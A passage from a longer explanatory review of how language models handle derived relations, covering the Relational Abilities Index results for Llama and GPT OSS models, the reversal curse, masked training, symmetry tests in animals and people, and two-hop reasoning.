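The Relational Abilities Index is a test in which people read premises about nonsense words and judge a conclusion. Behavior analysts have proposed it as a stand-in for an intelligence test. Each version of the test has fewer than 70 trials. In *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) used derivation tables to generate 1,364 unique problems of this kind. They made ten versions of each problem with different nonsense syllables, 13,640 in all.

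Most problems had one to five relevant premises. Half of the problems also included an irrelevant premise about one of the words. The conclusion was valid in half of all the problems, so always answering "yes" would score 50 percent, the same as guessing. Raemaekers and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". They later reran all the problems with the premises in random order.

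Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, are ordinary language models with 70 and 405 billion weights. They had to answer at once under these instructions. The other two, OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B and 120B, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. All four are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the premises in their natural order and then shuffled. "Viewpoint" problems involve relations that depend on who is speaking, such as "here" and "there".

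| Relations | Unique problems | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | GPT OSS 20B | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, different | 152 | 71 / 78 | 83 / 89 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 92 |
| Same, opposite | 488 | 55 / 55 | 61 / 58 | 91 / 89 | 94 / 89 |
| More, less | 72 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 94 |
| Before, after | 72 | 99 / 98 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 94 |
| Contains, part of | 72 | 93 / 91 | 99 / 97 | 87 / 87 | 99 / 93 |
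| Viewpoint | 48 | 87 / 85 | 92 / 94 | 88 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| Analogy | 52 | 47 / 48 | 55 / 55 | 83 / 78 | 84 / 80 |
| Function | 408 | 69 / 66 | 82 / 73 | 97 / 93 | 99 / 92 |

(The paper's text gives Llama 70B 55 percent on analogies, but its table of results has 47.)

The Llama models handled comparisons almost perfectly and did little better than chance on opposites. Averages exaggerate this gap because the same-opposite block has a larger share of long problems. The generator used every sequence of relations that leads to an answer. For n premises, there are 2ⁿ such sequences of "same" and "opposite", but only two of "more" and "less", because mixing "more" and "less" leaves the answer undetermined. The block sizes match these counts exactly if each single premise produced four problems and each longer sequence produced eight. In that case, 256 of the 488 same-opposite problems have five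 premises, compared with 16 of the 72 more-less problems.

The mix explains only part of the gap. When Raemaekers and colleagues looked at each length separately, all four models stayed near the maximum on comparisons from one premise to five. On same-opposite and same-different problems, the Llama models fell from the maximum to chance as the number of premises increased, while the GPT OSS models lost about ten percentage points. So the Llama models could reverse a single "opposite" but failed when a problem contained several.

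They also tended to answer "yes". On same-opposite problems, they scored lower when the correct answer was "no", and also when the prompt included an irrelevant premise. The GPT OSS models had the opposite tendency, scoring 10 to 15 points higher when the correct answer was "no".

Shuffling the premises made little difference to most scores, which rules out a strategy that depends on reading them as an ordered chain. The exception is GPT OSS 120B, which lost between five and eight points in six of the eight blocks, including on simple comparisons, where the smaller GPT OSS model lost almost nothing. Because the drop was so similar across blocks, it may have little to do with the relations themselves. Explaining it would require examining the wrong answers.

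On viewpoint problems, accuracy dropped most when the question swapped the two viewpoints, for instance by asking what would be here "if here were there". Llama 405B handled these swaps best and had the highest score in the block, the only block where it beat both reasoning models.

### When the words have meanings

The function problems test a narrow form of transformation of function. Each one gives a nonsense word a meaning, a price or a time, and the model has to answer a question about another word related to it. In one example, AGU means "yes", BUR has the same meaning as AGU, and LOP has the opposite meaning of BUR. The question is whether LOP means "yes".

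Adding a meaning to the chain does not seem to explain the Llama models' lower scores here. Raemaekers and colleagues found that the errors were confined to same-different and same-opposite chains, and same-opposite chains make up 248 of the 408 function problems if sequences are counted as before. If Llama 405B had done exactly as well on each relation as it did without meanings, it would have scored about 73 percent, but it scored 82 percent. For Llama 70B, the expected score is 67 percent and the actual score is 69 percent. With shuffled premises, both models came within about three points of the expected score.

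These problems are still questions about what a word means. Raemaekers and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which the prompt tells the model to respond "yes" to GUK, adds that TOK is the opposite of GUK, and then presents TOK. The model would have to act on the derived relation instead of judging a sentence about it.

### The analogy scores

An analogy problem gives two premises, such as "A is more than B" and "B is more than C", and the task is to judge whether A is to B as B is to C. The answer key lists "yes" as correct. Raemaekers and colleagues point out that "no" is defensible, because A might exceed B by five while B exceeds C by twenty.

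The scores suggest that this happened. Models did much better on analogies about sameness, difference and opposition, which don't involve amount. On comparisons, the Llama models scored below 25 percent and the GPT OSS models about 50. The Llama models were mostly giving the answer that the key marked wrong, which guessing can't explain on yes-or-no questions.

But the "different amounts" reading doesn't explain all the results. Some invalid problems ask whether the two relations are *different*, and a model that took the amounts to differ would incorrectly answer "yes". Yet scores on comparisons rose when the conclusion was invalid. If the invalid comparison problems had that wording, a general tendency to answer "no" would explain the pattern better. Either way, the analogy block is poor evidence about whether these models can compare relations. It is also an odd test of derivation, since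 a model can answer by checking whether the same relation word appears in both premises.

People find analogies hard too. Raemaekers and colleagues cite a study in which adults took a 69-trial version of the Relational Abilities Index and scored between 80 and 90 percent on same-different, same-opposite, more-less and before-after problems, but around 65 percent on analogies. The GPT OSS models scored higher in every category, but nobody has given people the models' set of problems. The published reviews of the paper show that Raemaekers and colleagues first claimed the models performed as well as people or better, and withdrew the claim when reviewers objected that the tests didn't match. They were right to withdraw it, because the people's average may come from problems with much shorter chains.

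### Newer models and harder questions

All four models are now well behind the strongest ones, so their failures don't show that language models in general have the same limits. More recent studies used different problems, but they help explain the pattern.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models in 14 settings, including family trees, orderings and equivalence relations. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, and the model answered a question about an unstated one. Models with more than about ten billion weights answered correctly in most settings without writing out any reasoning, and accuracy was as high with random three-letter names as with ordinary ones. These results agree with the Llama models' good scores on short chains.

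Qin and colleagues then tested whether the models combine the two links as they read or store them separately and combine them only when a question requires it. A model that combines them as it reads would have stored Carol as Alice's granddaughter by the end of "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol." They ran a second prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother, copied the model's internal activity for the end of that prompt, and pasted it into the first. If the model had stored Carol's relation to Alice in advance, its answers should now have followed the second prompt. Mostly they still followed the first, so the models were combining the links at question time. On some family-tree questions, however, the answers followed the second prompt.

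If models combine links only when asked, longer chains should be harder because there are more links to combine at once, and writing out the steps should help. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found both effects. They gave language models statements ranking people by height in invented orderings, then asked about pairs at various distances. For 15 of 18 models, accuracy fell as the distance grew, while on real-world facts such as the populations of countries it rose. Forty human participants showed the same contrast between new orderings and one they had learned by heart. Models did better on the new orderings when they could reason in writing, and they needed more reasoning for distant pairs. The Llama models in the Ghent study weren't allowed to reason in writing.

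Those Llama models were still nearly perfect on five-premise comparisons, possibly because they used a shortcut. In a chain of "more than" statements, the largest item is never on the "less" side, so a learner can place it without combining statements. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, observed this behavior in a small transformer. They trained it on prompts that each ranked seven images in a new order, and asked it only about neighbors in the ranking. It learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy the answer. It failed on pairs that weren't neighbors, unless one of the images was at the top or bottom of the ranking.

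Every question in the Ghent study is about the two ends of the relevant chain, so the Llama models could have used the shortcut, but it isn't clear that they did. The shortcut would make the most distant pairs the easiest, since those are the ends, yet most of the models that Russin and colleagues tested did worse on those pairs. Asking about pairs in the middle of a chain would show whether the Llama models use the shortcut.

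When Geerts and colleagues also trained the transformer on pairs that weren't neighbors, it did learn to infer the order. Relational frame theory would predict roughly this, because it treats deriving relations as a learned skill.

Nonsense words matter too, because a test with familiar words would partly measure what a model has already learned about them. Russin and colleagues also gave models rankings that contradicted real-world facts. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, direct answers were more accurate when the premises agreed with the facts than when they reversed them. Written reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed premises in 98 of the 110.

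A larger gap in the Ghent problems is that they all have a definite answer, because the generator left out combinations that don't determine one. A model that always drew some conclusion would lose no points for it. Qin and colleagues report that their models do not reliably answer "Unknown" when they should, for example when Alice is taller than Beth, Beth is shorter than Carol, and the question is whether Alice is taller than Carol. Someone who relies on a model's deductions needs to know about unsupported conclusions at least as much as about missed ones, and "nothing follows" is also an entry in the derivation table.

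### Deduction from statements, or relations from feedback

The words "opposite of" in a problem identify which row of the derivation table applies. The model has already learned from its training text how opposites work, and only the nonsense words are new. A high score therefore shows that it can apply known rules to new terms. This kind of deduction from statements is useful in its own right, since models are also given company policies and patient notes as statements.

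Matching-to-sample requires more, because the learner gets only feedback and is never told that A1 and B1 are "the same". Even when experimenters use cues for "same" and "opposite", the cues start out meaningless. In the NARS experiment described earlier, the program had to learn from feedback what the cue OPPOSITE implied. *From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* reports that the program reached 100 percent accuracy before the experimenters introduced new stimuli. A language model could solve every problem in the Ghent study and still treat a rewarded pairing as a one-way rule.

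Comparing the two would require testing the same relations in both forms. That should now be easier, because *Open-Source Tools for Studying Relational Reasoning* (Raemaekers, De Houwer and Finn, 2026) presents software that generates both matching-to-sample procedures and sentence problems from one set of derivation tables.

An experimenter can give a language model feedback without retraining it by adding the result of each trial to the prompt. The model then receives a "win" only as more text. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, studied what happens when such feedback conflicts with a statement. In behavior analysis, a contingency is the link between a choice and its consequences. People who have been given a rule are often slow to notice when the contingencies change and the rule stops working.

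Four models that were at the frontier in January 2026 played rock-paper-scissors and chose an opponent, Sam or Alex, for each game. For the first 40 games, one opponent, say Sam, gave them a 70 percent chance of winning, with 15 percent each for a tie and a loss. For the next 40, the odds reversed, making Alex the better choice. Some prompts contained a rule, such as that Sam was "not very good at this game", and others didn't. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt also tested the models with extended reasoning on and off.

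With the rule in the prompt, all four models were slow to adapt. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash responded more to the change. Extended reasoning made only a limited difference. If "reversed" means that Sam now won 70 percent of the games, a model that stuck with Sam would win six of the last 40 games on average instead of 28.

The experiment didn't test derived relations, but it is relevant to experiments that do. When a prompt both describes a relation and shows the results of past trials, some models may make little use of the results. To learn whether a relation can emerge from feedback, an experimenter has to leave the description out.

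### A different test with a similar name

Relational matching-to-sample differs from the equivalence tests in the rest of this research, though the two are easy to confuse. The learner sees a pair of items as the sample and chooses between two other pairs, matching sameness with sameness or difference with difference. If the sample is AA, the correct choice is BB rather than CD. If the sample is AB, the correct choice is CD rather than EE. The learner can work out the answer from the items shown. In an equivalence test, the learner can't tell from the stimuli which ones belong together and has to rely on earlier training, so it could pass either test and fail the other.

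*Language Models Do Not Possess the Uniquely Human Cognitive Ability* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and five small open-weight models, each with about seven billion weights, failed the relational version. The prompt explained the game, gave two examples and told the model after every choice whether it was right. In a longer version with words instead of letters, two of the small models were still at chance after 100 trials. GPT-4 could restate the rules correctly and still choose the wrong pair.

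The title's conclusion no longer holds for newer models. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a version of the task with pictures. The model sees two sample images that share a pattern, such as small-large-small, and a made-up name. It then decides which of two other images has the same name. One repeats the pattern with new shapes, and the other reuses the samples' shapes but breaks the pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image with the same pattern every time.

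Smaller models often preferred the familiar shapes. GPT-5.4-mini chose the pattern 32 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 43 percent, but with step-by-step reasoning these figures rose to 83 and 100 percent. Minegishi and colleagues treat the choice as a preference, because the made-up name could refer to the shapes or the pattern. A low figure here therefore differs in kind from GPT-4's failure, which came after the prompt had spelled out the rule. On a harder version, in which the images shared only equality of number, GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5 percent of the time.

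## Symmetry and the reversal curse

Even the weaker models in the Ghent study could reverse a single relation stated in the prompt. But a language model that learned "A is B" in training often can't produce A at all when given B if the prompt doesn't state the relation. AI researchers call this the reversal curse.

The reversal test has the same design as the symmetry test, except that a language model usually learns from sentences that name the relation, and it has to produce A unaided instead of choosing it from a few comparison stimuli. Having options to choose from greatly affects the results.

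### Invented celebrities

The name comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on facts about celebrities who don't exist, for instance that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts always put the name first and another thirty always put the description first. Thirty more appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts can be turned around. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. Berglund and colleagues then asked about the first two groups in new wording. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, gave these percentages of correct answers:

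| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 percent score is low partly because the model had to reproduce a description word for word. A behavior analyst would discount that row because the model hadn't mastered the baseline relations. The second row doesn't have that problem, and its reverse score is still nearly zero.

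A model might have learned something about the reverse direction even if it can't produce the whole name. To test this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name after its description with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve fine-tuning runs across four model sizes. The correct name was slightly less probable in eleven of the runs, but all twelve used the same 30 facts, so this may only reflect which names those facts contained. Different training settings, another family of models and a dataset more than ten times larger didn't help either.

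Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33 percent of the time. They treat this as tentative evidence because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Tom Cruise's mother, for example, probably appears far more often in sentences that start with his name than with hers.

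### Why next-token training runs one way

A next-token model predicts each token from the ones before it. If A and B stand for whole names, training on "A is B" raises the sum

log p(A) + log p(is | A) + log p(B | A is)

where the bar means "given". Only the last term connects A with B, and it makes B more probable after A. A question about B depends on p(A | B is), which isn't in the sum.

This alone isn't conclusive, because a model could use the same weights for both predictions, and then raising one would raise the other. Berglund and colleagues sketch why that doesn't happen. An update on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense to alter the representation of B as well, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on how well it could later predict A from B.

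*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". In this model, the weight w(A→B) determines how strongly A in the input supports B as the output, and a separate weight, w(B→A), does the same for the reverse. Training on "A is B" strengthens only w(A→B), because B is never the input when A is the answer. The probability of B given A approaches one, while the probability of A given B never rises above a random guess. The lookup table in Carrillo and colleagues' simulations had the same limitation. The proof doesn't cover large models, which have many layers, but it predicts the flat probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured.

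Masked training works differently. It hides some of the words and has the model fill them in from both sides, as BERT does. When "[blank] is B" comes up, B is the input and A is the answer, so w(B→A) grows. Jeon and colleagues prove that one training step raises it by at least

η · α · (1 − p(A))

where η is the step size, α is the share of attention that the blank gives to B, and p(A) is the probability the model already assigns to A.

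In the one-layer model, what the model learned can carry over to the test question, "B is [blank]", even though the word order is different, because the weight w(B→A) doesn't depend on B's position. Only the attention changes, and Jeon and colleagues show that the attention scores for the two word orders are positively correlated on average, under a statistical assumption that they admit is an idealization. A masked model therefore learns two one-way weights and can use each in either word order.

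### Masked training and what it stores

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared the two kinds of training on four sets of facts. In each, the models saw many facts in both directions and some only forward, and the test asked for the reverse of those. Ordinary next-token training stayed near 0 percent. For masking, they used BERT and also a next-token model, Gemma 3, that read a copy of each sentence with words hidden before the full sentence. (For the first row below they trained small models from scratch.) These are the results for three of the sets, in percent correct:

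| Facts | BERT-style masking | Next-token model with masked copies | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column is the most informative. It shows accuracy when Coda-Forno and colleagues hid other words but never the source, which is the A in "A is B" and the answer to the reverse question. No model then had to work out A from B, and accuracy fell to zero. The gap between the two masking methods is harder to interpret, because BERT and Gemma differ in much more than their training.

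Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that a masked model stores a fact once and uses it in both directions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it filled in the missing entity, for 20 facts and their reverses. The activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. For the next-token model with masked copies, the classifier couldn't distinguish a reverse from an unrelated fact. For BERT, it mostly confused reverses with other facts about the same source. They conclude that the model keeps two entries, one for each direction.

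The activity measurements are weaker evidence for this than the zeros in the table. A model about to output "Daphne Barrington" should be in a different state from one about to output the title of her film, even if both answers come from a single record. Coda-Forno and colleagues also point out that the classifier could detect only linear patterns. Still, we would expect two entries from Jeon and colleagues' account, w(A→B) and w(B→A).

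Filling in "[blank] is B" trains the masked models from B to A, so their success isn't symmetry by Sidman and Tailby's definition. The models derived only the change of word order.

### Choosing from a list

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the failure persists in multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data. They asked each question both in open form and with four options, where guessing would score 25 percent. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. For open questions, the score is the percentage of the right answer's words that appeared in the response.

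| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name | 92–97 | 65–75 |
| Name first | description (reversed) | 0–4 | 65–78 |
| Description first | description | 85–94 | 22–31 |
| Description first | name (reversed) | 5–11 | 24–28 |

After name-first training, the models could hardly ever produce a name from its description, but in multiple choice they picked the correct name for a description as often as the correct description for a name. After description-first training, their multiple-choice answers were no better than chance, even on questions they answered almost perfectly without options.

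Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' habit of starting from names. When they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a person's name, even for facts they had learned with the description first. If training put the name first, a model with this habit can go through the listed names, recall what it learned about each person, and compare that with the question. But if training always put the description first, the names don't help the model recall the descriptions. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Given four names, it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, and chose him.

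A simpler explanation for the successes is that the models chose whichever name had appeared with the description in training. Lin and colleagues answer that the description-first facts paired names and descriptions just as often, but the models did no better than guessing on those.

Matching-to-sample is multiple choice, so a model can pass a symmetry test without any association from B to A. If a model has learned A to B, and the test shows B1 with A1, A2 and A3 as comparisons, the model can recall the trained partner of each comparison and choose the one that leads to B1. This still counts as symmetry, which is defined by what the learner chooses, but it doesn't show that the model can produce A1 when A1 isn't listed. For example, a developer who has taught a model which drug a brand name refers to can't infer from a matching score that the model will produce the brand name when a user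 mentions the drug.

Kent did better than this. He read printed words aloud, the reverse of what Sidman had taught him, without a list of options. To test whether a model can do the same, an experimenter should ask every question with and without such a list, and train some pairs in each order to detect a bias like the one Lin and colleagues found.

Showing both items isn't always enough either. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland had people and three fine-tuned models of about 70 billion weights learn a ranking of five famous Americans by supposed skill at chess. They learned it from true-or-false statements about neighbors in the ranking, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The models got every trained statement right but scored at chance when the test reversed the order of the names. The 54 people who had learned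 the statements averaged 86 to 90 percent on the whole test. The models' training may have been too narrow, with eight statements repeated 75 times, whereas Lin and colleagues' models saw each fact in many paraphrases.

Format also matters for more recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They looked only at facts that a model could complete when shown the original passage. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of these in the direction of the passage and 74 percent in reverse. In multiple choice, none of the models found reverse questions harder, and nine found them easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them. But a model that checks each option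 in the forward direction would produce the same scores. These facts also appear outside Wikipedia, so the models may have read many of them in both orders, which would explain why the gap is so much smaller than with invented celebrities.

Letting GPT-5 reason before answering reduced the gap from about nine points to two. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) suggests how reasoning might help. It describes a model trained to propose its own candidate answers and check each one against what it remembers about that person. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, this model got some reversals right, while fine-tuning alone produced none even with repeated attempts. But the model was seldom right on its first try, and it did better when the facts were in the prompt.

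### Pigeons, baboons and people

Most animals fail symmetry tests too. When Sidman and colleagues tested monkeys, baboons and preschool children in 1982, most of the children passed and none of the animals did. In *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues summarize later studies, in which pigeons generally failed and one of three chimpanzees showed symmetry but lost it over repeated tests. The best evidence of symmetry in animals came from a sea lion. Jitsumori and colleagues suspect that the matching procedure is poorly suited to animals.

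More sensitive measures do detect traces of symmetry. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* reports an experiment in which baboons learned A to B and then B to A, with either the same pairs or swapped ones. At first they were right 54.1 percent of the time with the same pairs and 45.6 percent with swapped pairs, where guessing would give 50. They also needed about a third less training than expected with the same pairs and about three quarters more with swapped pairs. They had learned something about the reverse direction, though far too little to pass an equivalence test. Berglund and colleagues looked for a similar trace in language models by measuring probabilities and didn't find one.

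One explanation for the pigeons' failures closely resembles one for the models' failures. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, describe Peter Urcuioli's theory that a pigeon treats a stimulus as two things depending on whether it appears as a sample or a comparison. If so, B is a new stimulus to the pigeon when it appears as a sample in the symmetry test, even though the pigeon learned to choose B as a comparison. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that transformers fail to connect an entity in their input with the same entity in their output. The feedforward network with separate input units for samples and comparisons was built with the same limitation.

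Human success on symmetry tests may also result partly from the procedure. Navarro and Wasserman cite Chartier and Fagot, who reviewed 37 studies of symmetry in humans and found faults in nearly all of them. In most of the studies, the sample was still on the screen when the comparisons appeared, so participants saw A and B together and may have learned both directions at once. If so, their training was more like masked training than next-token training.

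Navarro and Wasserman designed a test without this fault. Participants learned, for example, to choose pattern 5 for object 5, but on other trials pattern 5 was the sample, object 8 was correct, and object 5 was one of the wrong choices. Anyone who automatically reverses what they learn will be tempted by object 5 and make more mistakes on these trials than on similar ones without the conflict. People did make more mistakes, even when the sample disappeared a second before the comparisons appeared, and when none of the pairs in the experiment worked in both directions. Pigeons had shown no such difference in an earlier version of the task. So overlap on the screen can't be the whole reason people pass.

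### Practice at reversing

Relational frame theory holds that people reverse new pairs because they have practiced on many others. Schusterman and Kastak's experiments with a sea lion named Rio bear on this. They taught Rio 30 pairings from A to B and tested the reverse of six, of which Rio passed three. They then trained those six reversals directly and tested six more, and Rio passed five. With a further set of pairings, from B to C, Rio passed 10 reversals out of 12. Rio had to be right on the first trial to pass, so learning during the test can't account for these results.

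Dugdale and Lowe's two chimpanzees had much more practice, having learned over a long period to match symbols to objects and objects to symbols. When the researchers taught them to match new colors and shapes, both performed at chance on the reverse pairings. However, the chimpanzees' accuracy on the trained pairings also collapsed during the tests, so this is weak evidence that practice doesn't help.

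Language models can get far more practice at reversing relations than any animal. The simple reversals that Coda-Forno and colleagues used come from *Latent learning* (2025), which describes a world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own reverse. Training includes all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of their reversals, and the test asks for the other 200 reversals. The next-token model scored near zero despite all this practice.

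Other experiments have been more successful. Wang and Sun gave transformers the same kind of practice, with every fact about one group of entities in both directions and every fact about a second group in only one. They represented each entity by a single code instead of a name made up of several tokens. With ordinary next-token training, the models learned to reverse facts about the second group. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported each model's best test score from any point in training, which inflates the scores somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain how high they are. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a small pretrained model memorized 100 facts about mothers and then practiced reversing 50 of them. The more thoroughly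 it had memorized the facts, the better it reversed the other 50.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that a reversal question usually tests together. To get from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A", a learner has to know how "father" and "son" are related and recall the names in the opposite order. Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented families, including some for which the text gave only one direction. They then asked "Who is the son of A?", which changes the relation but keeps A before B. With suitable training, the models were right more than 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was far lower when a question put B first, and it made no difference whether the relation was one like "father" or one like "friend", which is the same in both directions.

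That suggests word order is the main cause of the curse. The models may not have known what "son" means. Zhu and colleagues drew the names for each fact at random, so A would usually appear in the training text with only one other person, and a model could answer "B" without using the relation. The same models scored near zero when the prompt introduced a new father and asked about the son.

Models did learn to answer those questions when Zhu and colleagues gave them more families. With 10,000 families, describing each one in ten different ways instead of once raised accuracy on pairs like "father" and "son" from 13.5 percent to 95 percent. Relational frame theory would predict much the same, because many varied examples produced a rule that worked for names the models had never seen. But those models had the fact in the prompt, and practice in reversing what they were reading helped far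 less with reversing facts they had learned earlier.

The theory doesn't distinguish between these two abilities, perhaps because they tend to go together in people. It describes the history that a learner needs and says little about what kind of learner can benefit from it. The failure on 200 held-out reversals rules out the strong version, on which enough examples will teach any learner to reverse. It doesn't refute the theory's account of children, and Wang and Sun's result suggests that a fairly small change in how a network represents entities can let it profit from the same examples. (Identity statements may be another remedy. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached about 50 percent with them.)

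### Is the reverse the right answer?

All of this assumes that a learner should reverse the relations it learns, but it's hard to see why it should in matching-to-sample. "If you see A, choose B" doesn't imply "if you see B, choose A", any more than "if the alarm rings, leave the building" implies that anyone who leaves should ring the alarm. Sidman and Tailby started from this point when they defined equivalence. Navarro and Wasserman's participants reversed pairings even though they received feedback that the reverse was wrong. The human tendency to reverse looks more like a habit that is useful for learning words than like a deduction.

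Sentences with "is" raise a similar doubt. In the comments on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader defended the models' failure as "proper caution", since "Socrates is a man" puts Socrates in a class and doesn't imply that a man is Socrates. Other readers replied that the test sentences don't have this ambiguity. "Uriah Hawthorne is *the* composer" picks out one person, and a competent reader can tell the two uses apart. One added that always reversing would be just as bad. The first reader's objection is stronger against the questions about real families, since a woman may have several sons. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat "A is B" as shorthand and consider only reverse questions whose answer follows from the fact.

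Caution also can't explain why models easily reverse the same kind of sentence when it is in the prompt. The test doesn't require "A is B" to logically entail "B is A". Berglund and colleagues point out that when "A is B" appears in ordinary text, "B is A" is more likely to appear too. A cautious model would therefore still make the right name slightly more probable, but the models they tested did not.

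In another experiment, which avoided the word "is," they fine-tuned Llama models on instructions for answering certain questions. Some instructions put the question first (answer this question with this answer), and others put the answer first (give this answer when you see this question). Both forms call for the same behavior. The models followed more than 80 percent of the question-first instructions and fewer than 7 percent of the answer-first ones.

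The reversal curse is a real failure when the trained sentence implies the answer to the reversed question. In a matching task with nonsense syllables, the trained pair doesn't imply its reverse, so a model that learns "given ZID, choose CUG" makes no logical error if it doesn't choose ZID when given CUG. This is a mistake only if the experimenter has told the model, or taught it with other pairs, that the relation works in both directions.

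## Transitivity and two-hop questions

A model that can't reverse what it has learned could still pass a transitivity test by following A to B and then B to C, in the direction it learned them. The model in the brand-name drug example has to do this to get from the brand to the warning about alcohol.

AI researchers test this ability with two-hop questions. Answering one takes two stored facts, joined through an entity that the question doesn't name.

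### One example in two formats

Suppose an experimenter wants to teach two links, ZID to CUG and CUG to VEK. In matching-to-sample, the experimenter pairs the syllables without any sentence around them, whereas for a two-hop question, the experimenter uses the syllables as names in sentences.

| | Transitivity test | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| First link | Given ZID, choose CUG | Zid's tutor is Cug |
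| Second link | Given CUG, choose VEK | Cug was born in Vek |
| Test | Given ZID, choose between VEK and syllables from other classes | In which town was Zid's tutor born? |
| Relations | One, never named | Two, both named |

A two-hop question specifies which links to follow and in what order. The transitivity test doesn't, so the learner has to treat "goes with" as transitive. Two-hop questions also work for the many relations that aren't transitive. "Who is the tutor of Zid's tutor?" is a valid question, even though that person isn't Zid's tutor. A model could therefore answer every two-hop question and still have no basis for choosing VEK when shown ZID. Failure on one test is a better guide to the other than success is, because a model that can't get from Cug to Vek without seeing Cug's name will have trouble with both.

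The matching version is hard to turn into an open question. If asked what goes with ZID, the model should answer CUG, because that is what it learned. The matching test works only because CUG isn't among the choices. The choices also help less than in a symmetry test, where a model can recall what each listed item leads to. It can't do this for VEK, the correct choice here, because VEK appeared in training only as an answer.

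In both formats, CUG is the answer in one link and the cue in the other. Of the three training structures, only the linear series gives one item both roles, so the other two don't compare well with two-hop questions.

The formats also differ in what the learner may do before answering. A person in a matching experiment can silently say "ZID, CUG, VEK". An experimenter can let a language model write out the same steps or make it answer immediately, and these two conditions produce very different results.

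### Facts learned separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented marriages and birthplaces. For example, one pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning steps, so that the models could learn to join facts. For another 243 pairs, the models saw only the single facts and were then tested on the two-hop questions.

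The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and in both, the right city was no more probable than a city taken from another question. Berglund and colleagues had found the same pattern for reversed facts.

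Models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document. But a document containing Russ, Hay and Showing also trains the model to predict Showing after Russ. A behavior analyst would say the learner had already seen A with C, so this result is weak evidence of transitivity.

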